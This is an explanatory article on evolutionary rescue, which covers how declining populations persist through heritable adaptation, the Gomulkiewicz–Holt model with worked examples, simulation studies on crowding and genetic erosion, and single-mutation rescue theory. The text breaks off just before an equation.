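# Evolutionary rescue: when declining populations adapt fast enough to persist

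## What evolutionary rescue means

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a declining population that would otherwise have gone extinct recovers through heritable adaptation. Conservation biologists hope for it in species whose habitats are changing. It is a problem for doctors and farmers, because populations of bacteria, tumour cells and insects sometimes adapt and recover from drugs or pesticides that should have wiped them out.

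Bacteria can go through the whole process in a few days. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) grew a common bacterium in vials for a day and then added the antibiotic streptomycin at doses that kill nearly every cell. They sampled the vials at intervals to count the living cells, and the numbers fell in every treated vial. In some, they kept falling until the researchers could find no living cells, between 30 and 53 hours after the dose. In others, they fell for 20 to 30 hours and then rose again, with the drug still in the vial. Nearly all the populations that recovered yielded resistant cells when tested, while most of the others, with few exceptions, were still sensitive to the drug when last sampled before dying out.

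Understanding evolutionary rescue requires distinguishing absolute fitness from relative fitness. Absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring per individual, and a population shrinks when this number is below one. Relative fitness is how well one type does compared with another, whether the population is growing or shrinking, so a type can have high relative fitness and still be headed for extinction.

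Suppose 1,000 individuals find themselves in a new environment. Of these, 990 belong to the ordinary type, with an absolute fitness of 0.5, and 10 carry a variant that raises it to 0.9. After ten generations about one ordinary individual and three or four carriers remain. The variant has gone from 1% of the population to nearly 80%, which is very fast adaptation, and the population is still dying. Now give the variant an absolute fitness of 1.2 instead:

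| Generation | Ordinary type (0.5) | Variant (1.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 248 | 14 | 262 |
| 4 | 62 | 21 | 83 |
| 7 | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| 10 | 1 | 62 | 63 |
| 15 | 0 | 154 | 154 |
| 26 | 0 | 1,145 | 1,145 |

The total population size follows a U-shaped curve, which Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, explain as the sum of two curves, one for the declining type and one for the growing type. The population's average absolute fitness rises above one because the ordinary type has become rarer, not because either type has become fitter. These curves are averages, and a real population that starts with only ten carriers might lose them all by chance. A rescue mutant is a variant whose absolute fitness exceeds one in the new environment. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, are explicit that being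 fitter than the ancestor is not enough.

The U also appears when adaptation depends on many genes rather than a single variant. In *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, Holt and Gomulkiewicz describe a trait of this kind, whose average shifts a little each generation towards what the new environment favours. The decline slows, stops and then reverses. Below some critical size, chance alone can wipe out even a well-adapted population. A population that adapts quickly may start growing again before it gets that small, while a slower one spends time below the critical size and needs luck as well as adaptation to survive.

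Either version works only if the variation is heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents in the trait that matters. Ramsayer and his colleagues checked this by growing cells from the recovered populations without the drug for a day, about seven generations, and then exposing them to it again. Cells that had merely entered a temporary tolerant state would have lost their protection by then, but these cells were still protected.

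### The three conditions

A recovery counts as evolutionary rescue when three things are true:

1. The population is declining towards extinction.
2. It would have gone extinct without evolution.
3. Heritable adaptation restores its growth.

Evolutionary rescue requires a population to be declining towards extinction, and not every shrinking population is. A herd that has outgrown its pasture has an absolute fitness below one for a while, but its decline stops once there is enough grass for the remaining animals. Holt and Gomulkiewicz distinguish the two cases by looking at births minus deaths at low density. If deaths exceed births even when there is plenty of room, thinning out will not stop the decline.

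Definitions differ in how severe the threat to the population must be. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* includes populations threatened with "decline and/or extinction" by environmental change, which would cover a pest population that a spray only slightly reduces. *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* requires a change so severe that average fitness drops below replacement and the population will die out unless it adapts. The stricter definition seems better, because the looser one would count any adaptation during a temporary decline as rescue.

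The requirement that the population would have died out without evolution is the difficult one to test, because it is a counterfactual. The record of a population that declined, adapted and recovered doesn't show what would have happened without the adaptation. The decline might have levelled off anyway, and more detail about the same population can't settle whether it would have.

Researchers have two ways around this problem. One is to run many replicate populations. In the streptomycin experiments, populations in which no resistant cells appeared died out under the same treatment, so researchers use them to estimate what would have happened to the survivors without resistance. This comparison has a weakness because the experimenters grouped the populations by outcome instead of preventing some from evolving. Ramsayer and colleagues partly addressed this by also varying the initial genetic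 diversity, and the more diverse populations survived more often.

The other way is to model the population with and without evolution. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* reports such a comparison for a plant facing earlier snowmelt. The model starts with 200 plants and an average absolute fitness of 0.88. Without evolution, fewer than two plants remain by the 38th generation, and because the species cannot fertilise itself, the population dies out. When one leaf trait evolves under the strongest selection the researchers observed, the population falls to about 20 between generations 34 and 44, then later grows past its starting size. The 0.88 is an assumption, so the comparison is only as reliable as that value.

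When the researchers added chance births and deaths to the same model, 4 of 10 populations that could evolve still went extinct within 75 generations. Evolution made survival more likely but did not guarantee it. *Ecological pleiotropy and indirect effects alter the potential for evolutionary rescue* defines rescue as a drop in the share of simulated populations that go extinct, whether or not any one of them follows a U-shaped curve. This definition suits the counterfactual rather well, because researchers can compare that share with and without evolution. However, they can't use it to tell whether evolution saved a particular surviving population.

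### Recoveries of other kinds

Several other processes can keep a population going, and they often run at the same time as evolution.

In demographic rescue, immigrants add numbers without making the residents better adapted. A population in poor habitat, where deaths exceed births, can persist as long as immigrants keep arriving from somewhere better, but it dies out if they stop. This is why Holt and Gomulkiewicz set up their basic case with a closed population, such as an insect on an oceanic island.

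Genetic rescue also begins with immigrants, but it works through their genes. In a small population, relatives mate, and their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful variant. Immigrants bring in different copies of the gene, which improves health and fertility. Whiteley et al. (2015) define genetic rescue as an increase in population fitness beyond what the immigrants contribute by their numbers.

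Genetic and evolutionary rescue overlap. *Indirect evolutionary rescue* treats genetic rescue as a special case of evolutionary rescue in which the helpful variants arrive by immigration. It seems more useful to distinguish the two by why the population was declining. Immigrants can reverse a decline caused by inbreeding even if the environment stays the same. But if the population was declining because its environment had changed, and selection then spread a variant that an immigrant brought in, that looks like evolutionary rescue.

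Plasticity is change in an individual's traits in response to its environment, without genetic change. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, place it in the first generation or so after the environment shifts, with genetic change following over later generations. A plastic response can reduce the initial decline, giving the population more time to evolve, but it can also be maladaptive and deepen the decline. If plasticity alone brings absolute fitness back above one, the population has recovered without evolving. But if the capacity for plasticity varies genetically and selection increases it, the recovery is evolutionary, and Chevin and Bridle count it as rescue.

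Rescue also differs from ordinary adaptation, which happens in a population that was never in danger. There, selection sorts types by relative fitness while the population size stays roughly steady, and if chance eliminates a useful mutation, another will probably arise. Alexander and colleagues note that a declining population produces fewer new variants than a stable one and is more likely to lose a beneficial mutation of a given advantage. Less genetic variation is available for adaptation as the decline continues.

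*Indirect evolutionary rescue* concerns a borderline case, in which a predator avoids extinction because its prey evolves. The predator would have gone extinct without that evolution, so the counterfactual holds, but the predator itself did not adapt. "Indirect" therefore seems the right qualifier.

### Two hard cases

The ordinary type alone would have been down to about its last individual by generation 10, but carriers of the earlier variant with an absolute fitness of 0.9 last until about generation 22. Evolution delays extinction, roughly doubling how long the population lasts, but this isn't rescue because the population never returns to growth.

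Gomulkiewicz, Krone and Remien (2017), in *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population*, concluded that adaptation tends to delay the extinction of doomed populations only slightly when it has to wait for new mutations. They compare a type that grows at a rate of 0.2 with one that shrinks at 0.2. For a population that starts at a density of one, the median time to extinction differs by only two time units, because a short run of bad luck can wipe out almost any population that small. For a growing type that starts from larger numbers, the chance of ever dying out falls geometrically with the starting size.

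Theorists can sort populations into those that go extinct and those that persist indefinitely, but experiments have to end, as Gomulkiewicz and colleagues point out. A population that is still alive at the last count may be recovering or slowly dying out. Renewed growth is therefore much better evidence of rescue than survival alone.

Growth can also be misleading, because the stress may have eased. If a drought ends or a drug breaks down in the vial, the population can follow the same U-shaped curve without evolving. Ramsayer and colleagues tested for this and found that the streptomycin could still kill sensitive cells after 72 hours with the bacteria. Outside the laboratory, the equivalent test would be to put the unadapted type into the present environment and see whether it grows. If it does, the improved environment caused the recovery, even if the population also adapted in the meantime.

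A mixture of the two cases is harder to classify. Suppose the 0.9 variant keeps a population alive until generation 15, when the rains return and the population starts to grow. Without evolution it would have died out before the rain came, so the counterfactual condition holds. But growth returned because of the rain, not because of adaptation, so this is not evolutionary rescue under the three conditions, even though the population needed evolution to survive. Someone who cared only about survival might reasonably count it. The strict reading has the advantage of separating populations that can now persist under the stress from those that only outlasted it and would decline again in the next drought.

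### Where the idea came from

The idea that a population might avoid extinction by evolving goes back at least to the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in the 1930s. The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson took up the speed of evolution in the following decade. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith later gave the idea its lasting form. Orr and Unckless report that he stressed how adaptation in a threatened population differs from ordinary adaptation, because it must happen before the population dies out.

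According to Chevin and Bridle, Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt named the idea in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995), an article in the journal *Evolution*. In a later chapter, the pair explained that they were drawn to the subject partly by the question of why species go extinct when their surroundings change, even though they often have plenty of genetic variation. Their answer was that population dynamics can constrain evolution, because the populations under the strongest pressure to adapt are also the closest to dying out.

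Medical researchers had been studying the same problem under another name, the "emergence" of drug resistance. Alexander and colleagues mapped the citations around influential theoretical papers from conservation and from drug resistance, and found few links between the two groups.

The 1995 article treats a single abrupt change in the environment, large enough to push absolute fitness below one. Conditions then stay constant while the population either adapts or goes extinct. How far the population must evolve is therefore fixed from the start, and its survival depends on how fast it adapts and how fast it shrinks. Separate models cover continual change, in which the trait value that selection favours keeps moving, and the same issue of *Evolution* carried a paper on that problem.

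## The Gomulkiewicz–Holt model: how fast is fast enough

Gomulkiewicz and Holt's 1995 model tracks a population's size and the average value of one of its traits from one generation to the next. Biologists can use it to calculate how small a population will get before it recovers from an abrupt environmental change, given how fast the population is shrinking and how fast the trait is evolving.

### From one generation to the next

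The trait might be body size, flowering date or tolerance of salt. Many genes influence it, each by a small amount, so its values in the population form a bell curve. The phenotypic variance, V_P, measures how spread out that curve is. The optimum is the trait value that gives the highest fitness in a given environment. Holt and Gomulkiewicz place the new optimum at zero, so an individual's trait value, z, is also its distance from the optimum. Its fitness is

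W(z) = W_max × exp[−z² / (2ω)]

W_max is the fitness of an individual exactly at the optimum, and "exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The symbol ω (omega) measures how far an individual can be from the optimum without losing much fitness. When ω is small, even a slight mismatch greatly reduces fitness.

Population growth depends on the average of this fitness over all individuals. If the average trait lies at a distance δ (delta) from the optimum, average fitness is

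W̄ = Ŵ × exp[−δ² / (2(V_P + ω))]

Ŵ is the population's average fitness once δ reaches zero. It is a little below W_max because individuals still vary and most miss the optimum.

Natural logarithms (ln) turn repeated multiplication into addition. The logarithm of average fitness is the growth rate per generation, which is positive when the population grows and negative when it shrinks. Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, write this rate as a maximum minus two loads, the variance load and the lag load. The variance load is the growth lost because individuals differ from one another. The lag load is the growth lost because the average trait differs from the optimum, and here it equals δ² / (2(V_P + ω)).

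The adapted growth rate, g = ln Ŵ, is the population's growth rate when there is no lag load. Just after the environment changes, the lag load is larger than g, so the population shrinks. The decline rate, r, is the difference between them, so the initial lag load equals r + g.

Selection and inheritance then move the average trait. Individuals near the optimum leave more offspring, so selection brings the average parent closer to the optimum than the average member of its generation. It closes a fraction V_P / (V_P + ω) of the distance. The offspring keep only part of that gain. How much they keep depends on heritability, h², the share of trait variation that passes to offspring and that selection can act on. In the next generation, the distance is k times what it was, where

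k = 1 − h² × V_P / (V_P + ω)

Suppose V_P is 1, ω is 4 and heritability is 0.5. Selection moves the average trait a fifth of the way to the optimum, and the offspring inherit half of that shift. The average therefore ends up 10% closer to the optimum, so k is 0.9. The next generation closes 10% of the remaining distance, so the trait moves quickly at first and slowly later. The review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* attributes this slowdown to the fitness curve becoming flatter near the optimum. If heritability is zero, k is 1 and the trait never moves.

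Combining the steps gives the population size after t generations, starting from N₀ individuals at an initial distance δ₀:

N_t = N₀ × Ŵᵗ × exp[−δ₀²(1 − k²ᵗ) / (2(V_P + ω)(1 − k²))]

Ŵᵗ is the growth the population would have had if it had been well adapted from the start. The last term is the total reduction in growth from maladaptation, the sum of the lag loads of all generations so far. This sum rises quickly in the early generations and then levels off, while Ŵᵗ keeps growing. The population shrinks while the sum is growing faster than Ŵᵗ and then grows, which produces the U-shaped curve.

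### The condition for rescue

Adaptation speed, λ (lambda), is the rate per generation at which evolution removes the lag load. The lag load is proportional to the square of the distance, so each generation multiplies it by k², and λ equals −2 ln k. If k is 0.9, λ is about 0.21 and the lag load shrinks by 19% each generation.

Holt and Gomulkiewicz compare N_t directly with a critical size, Nc, below which chance alone is likely to cause extinction. A shorter condition follows from their formula if time runs continuously instead of in whole generations. It is a derivation from the published equation, not a result in their chapter, and it takes three steps:

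1. After t generations, the lag load has fallen from r + g to (r + g) × e^(−λt).
2. The population stops shrinking when the lag load equals g, which happens after (1/λ) × ln(1 + r/g) generations.
3. Adding up the decline until that moment gives the deepest loss, D:

D = r/λ − (g/λ) × ln(1 + r/g)

D is in natural-log units, in which a loss of 2.3 is a tenfold fall and a loss of 4.6 is a hundredfold fall. The population stays out of danger if

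ln(N₀/Nc) > D

The ratio N₀/Nc is the population's starting margin, or how many times larger than the critical size it is when the environment changes.

In this condition, r/λ is the ratio of the speed of decline to the speed of adaptation. If g is very small, r/λ accounts for nearly the whole loss. A larger g reduces the loss because the population starts growing again before evolution has removed all of the lag load. For example, when r is 0.4 and λ is 0.1, a population with a g of 0.05 falls about 22-fold, while one with a g of 0.4 falls only about fourfold. A high growth rate after adaptation can therefore matter as much as rapid evolution.

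The short formula slightly understates the loss in species with separate generations, because the population declines at its initial rate for a whole generation before the trait first changes. Adding r/2 to D corrects for this almost exactly.

### A worked example

Take V_P = 1, ω = 4 and g = 0.1, and let the environment shift so that the average trait is 2.24 standard deviations from the optimum. The initial lag load is 0.5, so r is 0.4 and average fitness is about 0.67. Without evolution, a population of 1,000 would be down to its last individual after about 17 generations. With evolution, the exact formula gives these results for three levels of heritability:

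| Heritability | Lag load removed per generation | Generation of lowest size | Total fall | Lowest size, from 1,000 | Back to 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 8 | 3.8-fold | 261 | 26 generations |
| 0.25 | 10% | 16 | 12.6-fold | 79 | 51 generations |
| 0.125 | 5% | 32 | 137-fold | 7 | 101 generations |

All three populations start out shrinking at the same rate, and all three recover in the equations, but they spend different amounts of time at low numbers. If the critical size is 100, the population with a heritability of 0.5 never falls to that size. The one with a heritability of 0.25 is below it for 13 generations, and the one with 0.125 for 70.

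Halving the adaptation speed roughly doubles D, and because D is the logarithm of the required margin, this roughly squares the margin. A population that needed a margin of about 4 now needs one of about 13, and after another halving it needs 137. Slower adaptation both prolongs the decline and makes it steeper in each later generation.

No single ratio of decline to adaptation can therefore separate survival from extinction. The tolerable ratio depends on the starting margin. With r at 0.4 and g at 0.1, as in the example, the limits are:

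| Starting margin (N₀/Nc) | Largest tolerable r/λ | Lag load that evolution must remove per generation | Heritability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 11% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 5% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 3.5% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 15.1 | 2.6% | 0.07 |

Adaptation can be several times slower than decline and still be fast enough. A population that starts at ten times its critical size can survive even when r is three and a half times λ. Each further tenfold increase in starting size helps less. Raising it from 10 to 100 times the critical size halves the speed of adaptation needed, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 times lowers that speed by only about a quarter.

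### Starting size against maladaptation

Holt and Gomulkiewicz summarise the model in a diagram that separates populations that stay above the critical size from those that fall below it. The horizontal axis is initial maladaptation, δ₀² / (V_P + ω), which is twice the initial lag load. The vertical axis is Nc/N₀, the inverse of the starting margin. Large populations are therefore near the bottom, and a population that starts at its critical size is at the top.

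A curve separates the two regions. The region below and to the left, where populations are large and the shift is small, is labelled "certain persistence", and the region above and to the right is labelled "potential extinction". The diagram has one curve for a heritability of 0.25 and another for 0.75, and the region of certain persistence is larger at the higher heritability.

From this, Holt and Gomulkiewicz conclude that rare populations are highly vulnerable to even moderate change, and that strong change threatens large populations too. In the example, with a heritability of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, an initial maladaptation of 1 produces the fourfold fall in the table, 2 produces a 38-fold fall, and 3 produces a fall of about 440-fold. Yet the trait shift behind a maladaptation of 3 is only 1.7 times as large as the example's 2.24 standard deviations.

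Anything that reduces the initial distance therefore helps, and plasticity can do this. *Phenotypic plasticity in evolutionary rescue experiments* (Chevin, Gallet and colleagues, 2012) reviews a model of the effect by Chevin and Lande. If plasticity immediately covers a third of the distance in the example, without itself reducing fitness, the population with a heritability of 0.25 falls 1.6-fold instead of 12.6-fold.

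### Extinction as a threshold

In the equations, a population never dies out. As long as heritability is above zero, the trait keeps approaching the optimum and the population eventually grows, even if it has fallen to a thousandth of an individual. Alexander and colleagues count the treatment of extinction risk among the essential ingredients of any rescue model. Here it consists of one number, Nc, which the user has to choose.

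Real populations have no size at which extinction risk suddenly begins. In *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population*, the expected number of snowmelt plants never fell below about 20, so setting Nc at 10 would have classed them as safe, yet four of the ten simulated populations died out. Ten runs are too few to estimate the risk well, but they show that how far "certain persistence" can be trusted depends on the choice of Nc.

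Holt and Gomulkiewicz simulated every individual in populations that started with 32, 64 or 128 members and counted how often the populations reached zero. They ran most cases 400 times for 1,000 generations. Small populations and badly maladapted ones died out most often, as the equations suggest. Populations with more mutation survived longer, and species with more offspring tolerated larger shifts. The number of genes behind the trait made little difference, except that populations seemed to do worse when a single gene controlled it.

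Barfield and Holt (2016) ran a larger set of such simulations in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*. Increasing the starting population from 64 to 256 extended the range of shifts that populations could survive by about as much as increasing it from 256 to 1,024. This broadly agrees with the condition for rescue, which contains the logarithm of the starting size, so each fourfold increase adds the same benefit. Starting size mattered a great deal for intermediate shifts and very little for severe ones.

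The timing of the extinctions also fits the U-shaped curve. All populations lasted the first few generations because their numbers took time to fall far enough for chance to matter. In every set of runs that Barfield and Holt timed, more than half of the extinctions had happened by generation 15 and more than 90% by generation 23, and none came after generation 120. Because the environment did not change again, populations that survived the low point faced little further risk.

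Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, found that extinction risk can peak at intermediate population sizes when the genotype needed for survival was slightly harmful before the change. In a very small population, such a genotype may already be common by chance when the environment shifts. Their model concerns particular genotypes rather than a continuously varying trait, so their result limits the general advice that larger populations are safer but does not contradict the equations here.

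Chance also affects populations through the environment, because a run of bad years harms every individual at once. Ashander and colleagues modelled a sudden shift followed by random fluctuations, and counted the share of simulated populations that fell below a critical size. They point out that many populations may go extinct even when the expected population does not. Fluctuations also keep moving the optimum, so the average trait still misses it after the original lag has gone. This mismatch lowers the growth rate that the population can return to. If that rate falls below zero, the population will eventually die out, however quickly it adapted to the shift.

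### When heritability changes

The 1995 model holds heritability constant, which is a doubtful assumption for a population in steep decline. When few individuals breed, some gene variants disappear by chance (genetic drift), and adaptation slows.

Barfield and Holt added this feedback to the model by making heritability depend on population size, N:

h² = 0.5 × N / (N + 60)

Heritability is close to 0.5 in a very large population and half that when only 60 individuals remain. When heritability varied with population size in this way, a population that started at 1,000 declined and then recovered, while one that started at 700 declined towards zero, even though their starting heritabilities were nearly the same (0.47 and 0.46). With constant heritability, both would have recovered, and the smaller population would have had 70% of the larger one's numbers throughout.

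Because of this feedback, two populations that start out almost the same can have different fates. The smaller population evolves slightly more slowly, so its numbers fall further, which lowers its heritability and slows its evolution again. Its average fitness keeps rising, but too slowly to reach one. In the larger population, fitness reaches one soon enough that numbers and heritability start to increase, and adaptation accelerates. The outcome also depends on the steepness of the relationship between population size and heritability. When Barfield and Holt replaced the 60 in the formula with 70, the population of 1,000 was lost too.

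This version allows for extinction, since the population can now approach zero without recovering. However, Barfield and Holt call it a heuristic exercise because genetic variation is unlikely to follow population size so closely. Their simulations of individuals support this. In one set, heritability began at about 0.07 and rose while the population was shrinking, probably because some rare gene variants had become useful in the new environment, and genetic variation grows as such variants become more common. Heritability began to drop only around when the population reached its lowest point. In populations that later died out, it eventually fell below its starting value.

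The loss of variation is therefore delayed, and a population that recovers quickly may escape most of it. This makes the constant-heritability model a better guide to quick recoveries than to slow ones. Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater (2024), in *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution*, found a similar limit under a steadily moving optimum. They gave their simulated populations 1,000 genes of small effect to keep genetic variation stable, but intense, prolonged selection still reduced it.

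The same researchers studied generation length, another quantity that simple models hold constant. Maladaptation can lengthen or shorten generations, depending on whether it mainly reduces births or increases deaths. These changes made a large difference when the optimum kept moving, but had no significant effect on the largest sudden shift a population could survive. That makes sense in terms of r/λ, because both rates are per generation, so changing the generation length speeds up or slows down decline and adaptation together.

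The genetic variation that a population has when the environment changes may matter more than what happens to it later. Barfield and Holt let 100 populations evolve separately under the same conditions, then exposed 100 copies of each to the same environmental change. Populations persisted in 44% of the 10,000 runs, but copies of one starting population persisted in 3% of runs and copies of another in 98%. If the starting genetics had made no difference, nearly all of the 100 starting populations would have had persistence rates within about ten percentage points of the average.

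Initial genetic variance accounted for 53% of the differences in persistence. The average genetic value plus two standard deviations, a measure of how far the population's upper tail reached towards the new optimum, accounted for 68%. Two populations with the same heritability can differ in how far their tails reach. The bell curve in the equations always has a few individuals far out in the tail, but a real population may have none. This is also why *Failure of the fittest* (2026) concludes that infinite-population predictions are too optimistic for asexual species in rapidly changing environments.

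Each of the 100 starting populations had some copies that persisted and some that died out, so even complete knowledge of the starting genetics would have left most outcomes uncertain. The condition for rescue can separate hopeless cases from safe ones, but for cases in between it can at best give a probability of persistence.

### Crowding and the extinction vortex

The equations also assume that individuals do not compete with one another. In many real populations, individuals compete for food, light or nesting sites, and fitness falls as numbers rise, an effect called negative density dependence. According to Alexander and colleagues, analytical models of rescue usually leave it out. The Chevin and Lande model includes it and starts the population at its carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support.

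Scott Nordstrom and colleagues, in *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, simulated crowding and the loss of genetic variation together. Their populations started with 100 or 20 individuals and with either higher or lower genetic variation (heritabilities of about 0.5 and 0.33). A sudden shift then reduced fitness to about 0.65, not counting any effect of crowding. The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times for up to 50 generations and counted a population as rescued once its expected number of offspring per individual had exceeded one for three consecutive generations.

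| Starting population | Rescued without crowding | Rescued with crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 100, more variation | 92% | 71% |
| 100, less variation | 69% | 41% |
| 20, more variation | 44% | 36% |
| 20, less variation | 24% | 16% |

Crowding did the most harm to large populations, which are the safest in the classic model. In the simulations, competition reduced the expected number of offspring by about 30% when 100 individuals were present, but by only about 7% when 20 were. A large population therefore began to decline much faster than its maladaptation alone would suggest. In the condition for rescue, a large N₀ still increased the margin, but it also increased r. Competition weakened as numbers fell, but by then the population had lost much of its advantage.

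The large populations still did better than the small ones in every comparison. Crowding also delayed their recovery. The large populations with more variation that regained their starting size took an average of 20 generations to do so with crowding and 11 without.

The researchers' criterion for rescue is generous. Depending on the treatment, between 4% and 39% of the populations that met it later went extinct, and the highest percentage was in small, crowded populations with little variation. In some of the small populations, fitness or numbers were high enough from the start or after a single generation, probably more because of luck than adaptation. The percentages in the table are therefore upper estimates of lasting rescue within those 50 generations. They are still useful for comparing crowded with uncrowded populations, although crowding also made later extinction more likely.

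Losing genetic variation had opposite effects in the two settings. Without crowding, populations that lost variation ended up larger than predicted by a version of the 1995 model with constant variation. Once most individuals are near the optimum, less variation means that fewer of them miss it, so the variance load shrinks and average fitness rises. With crowding, populations spent longer at low numbers, where drift removed useful variants along with harmful ones, and they ended up smaller than the constant-variation model predicted. Assuming constant heritability can therefore make a forecast either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

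Competition can also change the direction of selection. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* starts from the same bell-shaped fitness curve as the 1995 model, then adds a step in which individuals with low trait values lose their chance to breed, as might happen if larger males drive smaller ones away from mates. Selection then favours high trait values wherever the optimum is. Competition therefore speeds adaptation if the new optimum is above the current average trait value, but hinders rescue if it is below.

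Populations that went extinct in Nordstrom and colleagues' simulations often entered an extinction vortex. Low numbers increase genetic drift, drift removes variation and fixes harmful variants, and the resulting loss of fitness reduces numbers further. The researchers aligned the extinct populations by extinction date and worked backwards. Over the last three generations, numbers and genetic variation both fell at an accelerating rate. In the final generation before extinction, populations lost an average of 17% of their remaining genetic variance, and adaptation had almost stopped.

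Part of this pattern comes from the method, since lining up populations by when they went extinct guarantees that numbers collapse at the end. The slowdown in adaptation is better evidence of a vortex, because a population can die out while it is still adapting. The slowdown began generations before the final collapse, whether or not the populations were crowded. A fixed λ overstates how much evolution could still do for these populations, and they needed a larger margin than the condition for rescue gives. The simulations left out new mutations, which would be rare in populations of this size over so few generations, so nothing could replace the variation the populations lost.

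## Rescue by a single mutation

In the many-gene model, adaptation starts as soon as the environment changes, and only its speed is uncertain. A bacterial population exposed to an antibiotic may not adapt at all. One mutation can be enough to make a cell resistant, but a population of a million cells may contain only one such cell, or none. The average number of resistant cells is a poor guide to survival. If populations of a given size produce an average of 0.3 resistant cells before they die out, most produce none, and some of the others lose theirs because the cell happens to die before it divides. Survival can therefore depend on chance events in a few cells, even in a very large population.

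In *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, Orr and Unckless (2008) calculated the chance of rescue for such a population. The environment changes once, and the absolute fitness of the ordinary type drops to 1 − r, so its numbers shrink by a fraction r each generation. For small r, this is nearly the same as the decline rate in the many-gene model. A mutation that arises with probability u per individual per generation raises fitness by s, to about 1 − r + s. Its carriers are rescue mutants only if s is larger than r.

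### The chance of rescue

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Count the mutants. A population of N₀ produces N₀u mutants in the first generation, N₀u(1 − r) in the next, and so on, with fewer each time because there are fewer individuals left to mutate. The whole series adds up to N₀u/r.
2. Find the chance that a mutant establishes, meaning that its descendants become numerous enough to be safe from bad luck. In a population of constant size, this chance is about 2s, a result that Haldane published in 1927. In a shrinking population it is only about 2(s − r), twice the mutant's own growth rate.
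3. Combine the two. The expected number of mutants that establish is 2(s − r) × N₀u/r. When events are rare and independent, the chance that none happens is e raised to minus the expected number. The chance of at least one, and so of rescue, is

P = 1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r]

Suppose the mutation arises in one individual in a million and s is 0.02. Each mutant then has a 2% chance of establishing if r is 0.01, and a 1% chance if r is 0.015.

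| Starting population | Mutants before extinction (r = 0.01) | Chance of rescue (r = 0.01) | Chance of rescue (r = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 18% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 86% | 49% |

A faster decline makes rescue less likely in two ways. When r rises from 0.01 to 0.015, the population produces a third fewer mutants before it dies out, and each mutant is half as likely to establish. Together, these effects reduce the expected number of successful mutants by two-thirds.

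The formula multiplies N₀u, the supply of mutants in the first generation, by (s − r)/r, the mutant's growth rate divided by the population's decline rate. For an even chance of rescue, this ratio has to be about 0.35 divided by N₀u. In the example, a population of a million produces one mutant in the first generation, so the mutant needs to grow only about a third as fast as the population declines. With 10,000 individuals, it would have to grow 35 times as fast as the population declines. A tenfold larger population makes up for a tenfold smaller ratio, so size matters more here than in the many-gene model, where the margin for survival depended only on the logarithm of the starting population.

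Orr and Unckless compared the formula with 10,000 simulated populations at each of several values of s, and it fitted well as long as s was modest. In species that carry two copies of each gene, 2N₀ replaces N₀ in the formula. If a mutation in any one of ten genes could save the population, the chance of rescue for 10,000 individuals rises from 2% to 18%, the same as for a population ten times as large with one such gene. Crowding made populations less likely to survive in their simulations, because most mutants arise early, when the population is still dense and competition slows their growth.

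The formula leaves out populations that survive through small changes in many genes, none of which would be enough alone. It suits microbes and insects facing a poison better than it suits a plant that has to flower at a different time.

### New mutations and existing variants

Some individuals may already carry the useful mutation when the environment changes. Each existing copy has the same chance of establishing as a new one, so comparing the two sources is a matter of counting copies. If the variant starts at frequency p₀, there are N₀p₀ existing copies, against the N₀u/r that mutation will produce later. In their 2014 article, Orr and Unckless concluded that standing variation is the likelier source of rescue when

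p₀ > u/r

With u at one in a million and r at 0.01, the dividing line is a frequency of one in 10,000. In a population of 10,000, a single carrier at the start therefore contributes as much to the chance of rescue as all the new mutants expected during the decline. Neither population size nor s affects the dividing line. A faster decline shifts the balance towards standing variation because fewer new mutants arise.

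A single carrier is still unlikely to save the population. For a 95% chance of survival, a population needs about 3/[2(s − r)] copies at the start, or 150 in this example. The chance of rescue depends on the number of copies, not their frequency, so 150 carriers help a population of ten thousand about as much as a population of ten million.

How many copies exist depends on what the mutation did before the environment changed. Orr and Unckless calculated the chance of rescue for 10,000 individuals with s at 0.03 and the same mutation rate:

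| Source of the rescue mutant | r = 0.01 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| New mutation | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Existing variant that used to reduce fitness by 1% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Existing variant that used to have no effect | 10.5% | 9.3% |

Doubling the decline rate cuts the chance of rescue by new mutation by three quarters but barely changes the chance of rescue by a formerly neutral variant. Selection never removed the neutral variant, so in some populations it had drifted to large numbers by the time it became useful. The optimistic figures in the last row depend on whether many variants go from having no effect to turning decline into growth, which is an open question.

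The average frequency of the formerly harmful variant can be a misleading guide to the chance of rescue. If the variant reduced fitness by 1% before the environment changed, populations contain one copy on average, the same as the expected number of new mutants when r is 0.01. Yet the chance of rescue is 2.2% instead of 3.9%. Drift leaves many populations with no copies and a few with several, and the extra copies raise the overall chance of rescue by less than the missing copies lower it. If every population had the average number, standing variation would be the more likely source of rescue whenever the earlier fitness reduction was below r. The 2008 formula accounts for the uneven distribution, and in this case the reduction must be below about 0.3%.

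### The course of a recovery

A rescued population follows the U-shaped curve described earlier, and the 2014 article gives an equation for its average. When the rescue mutant was present but rare at the start, the expected size after t generations is

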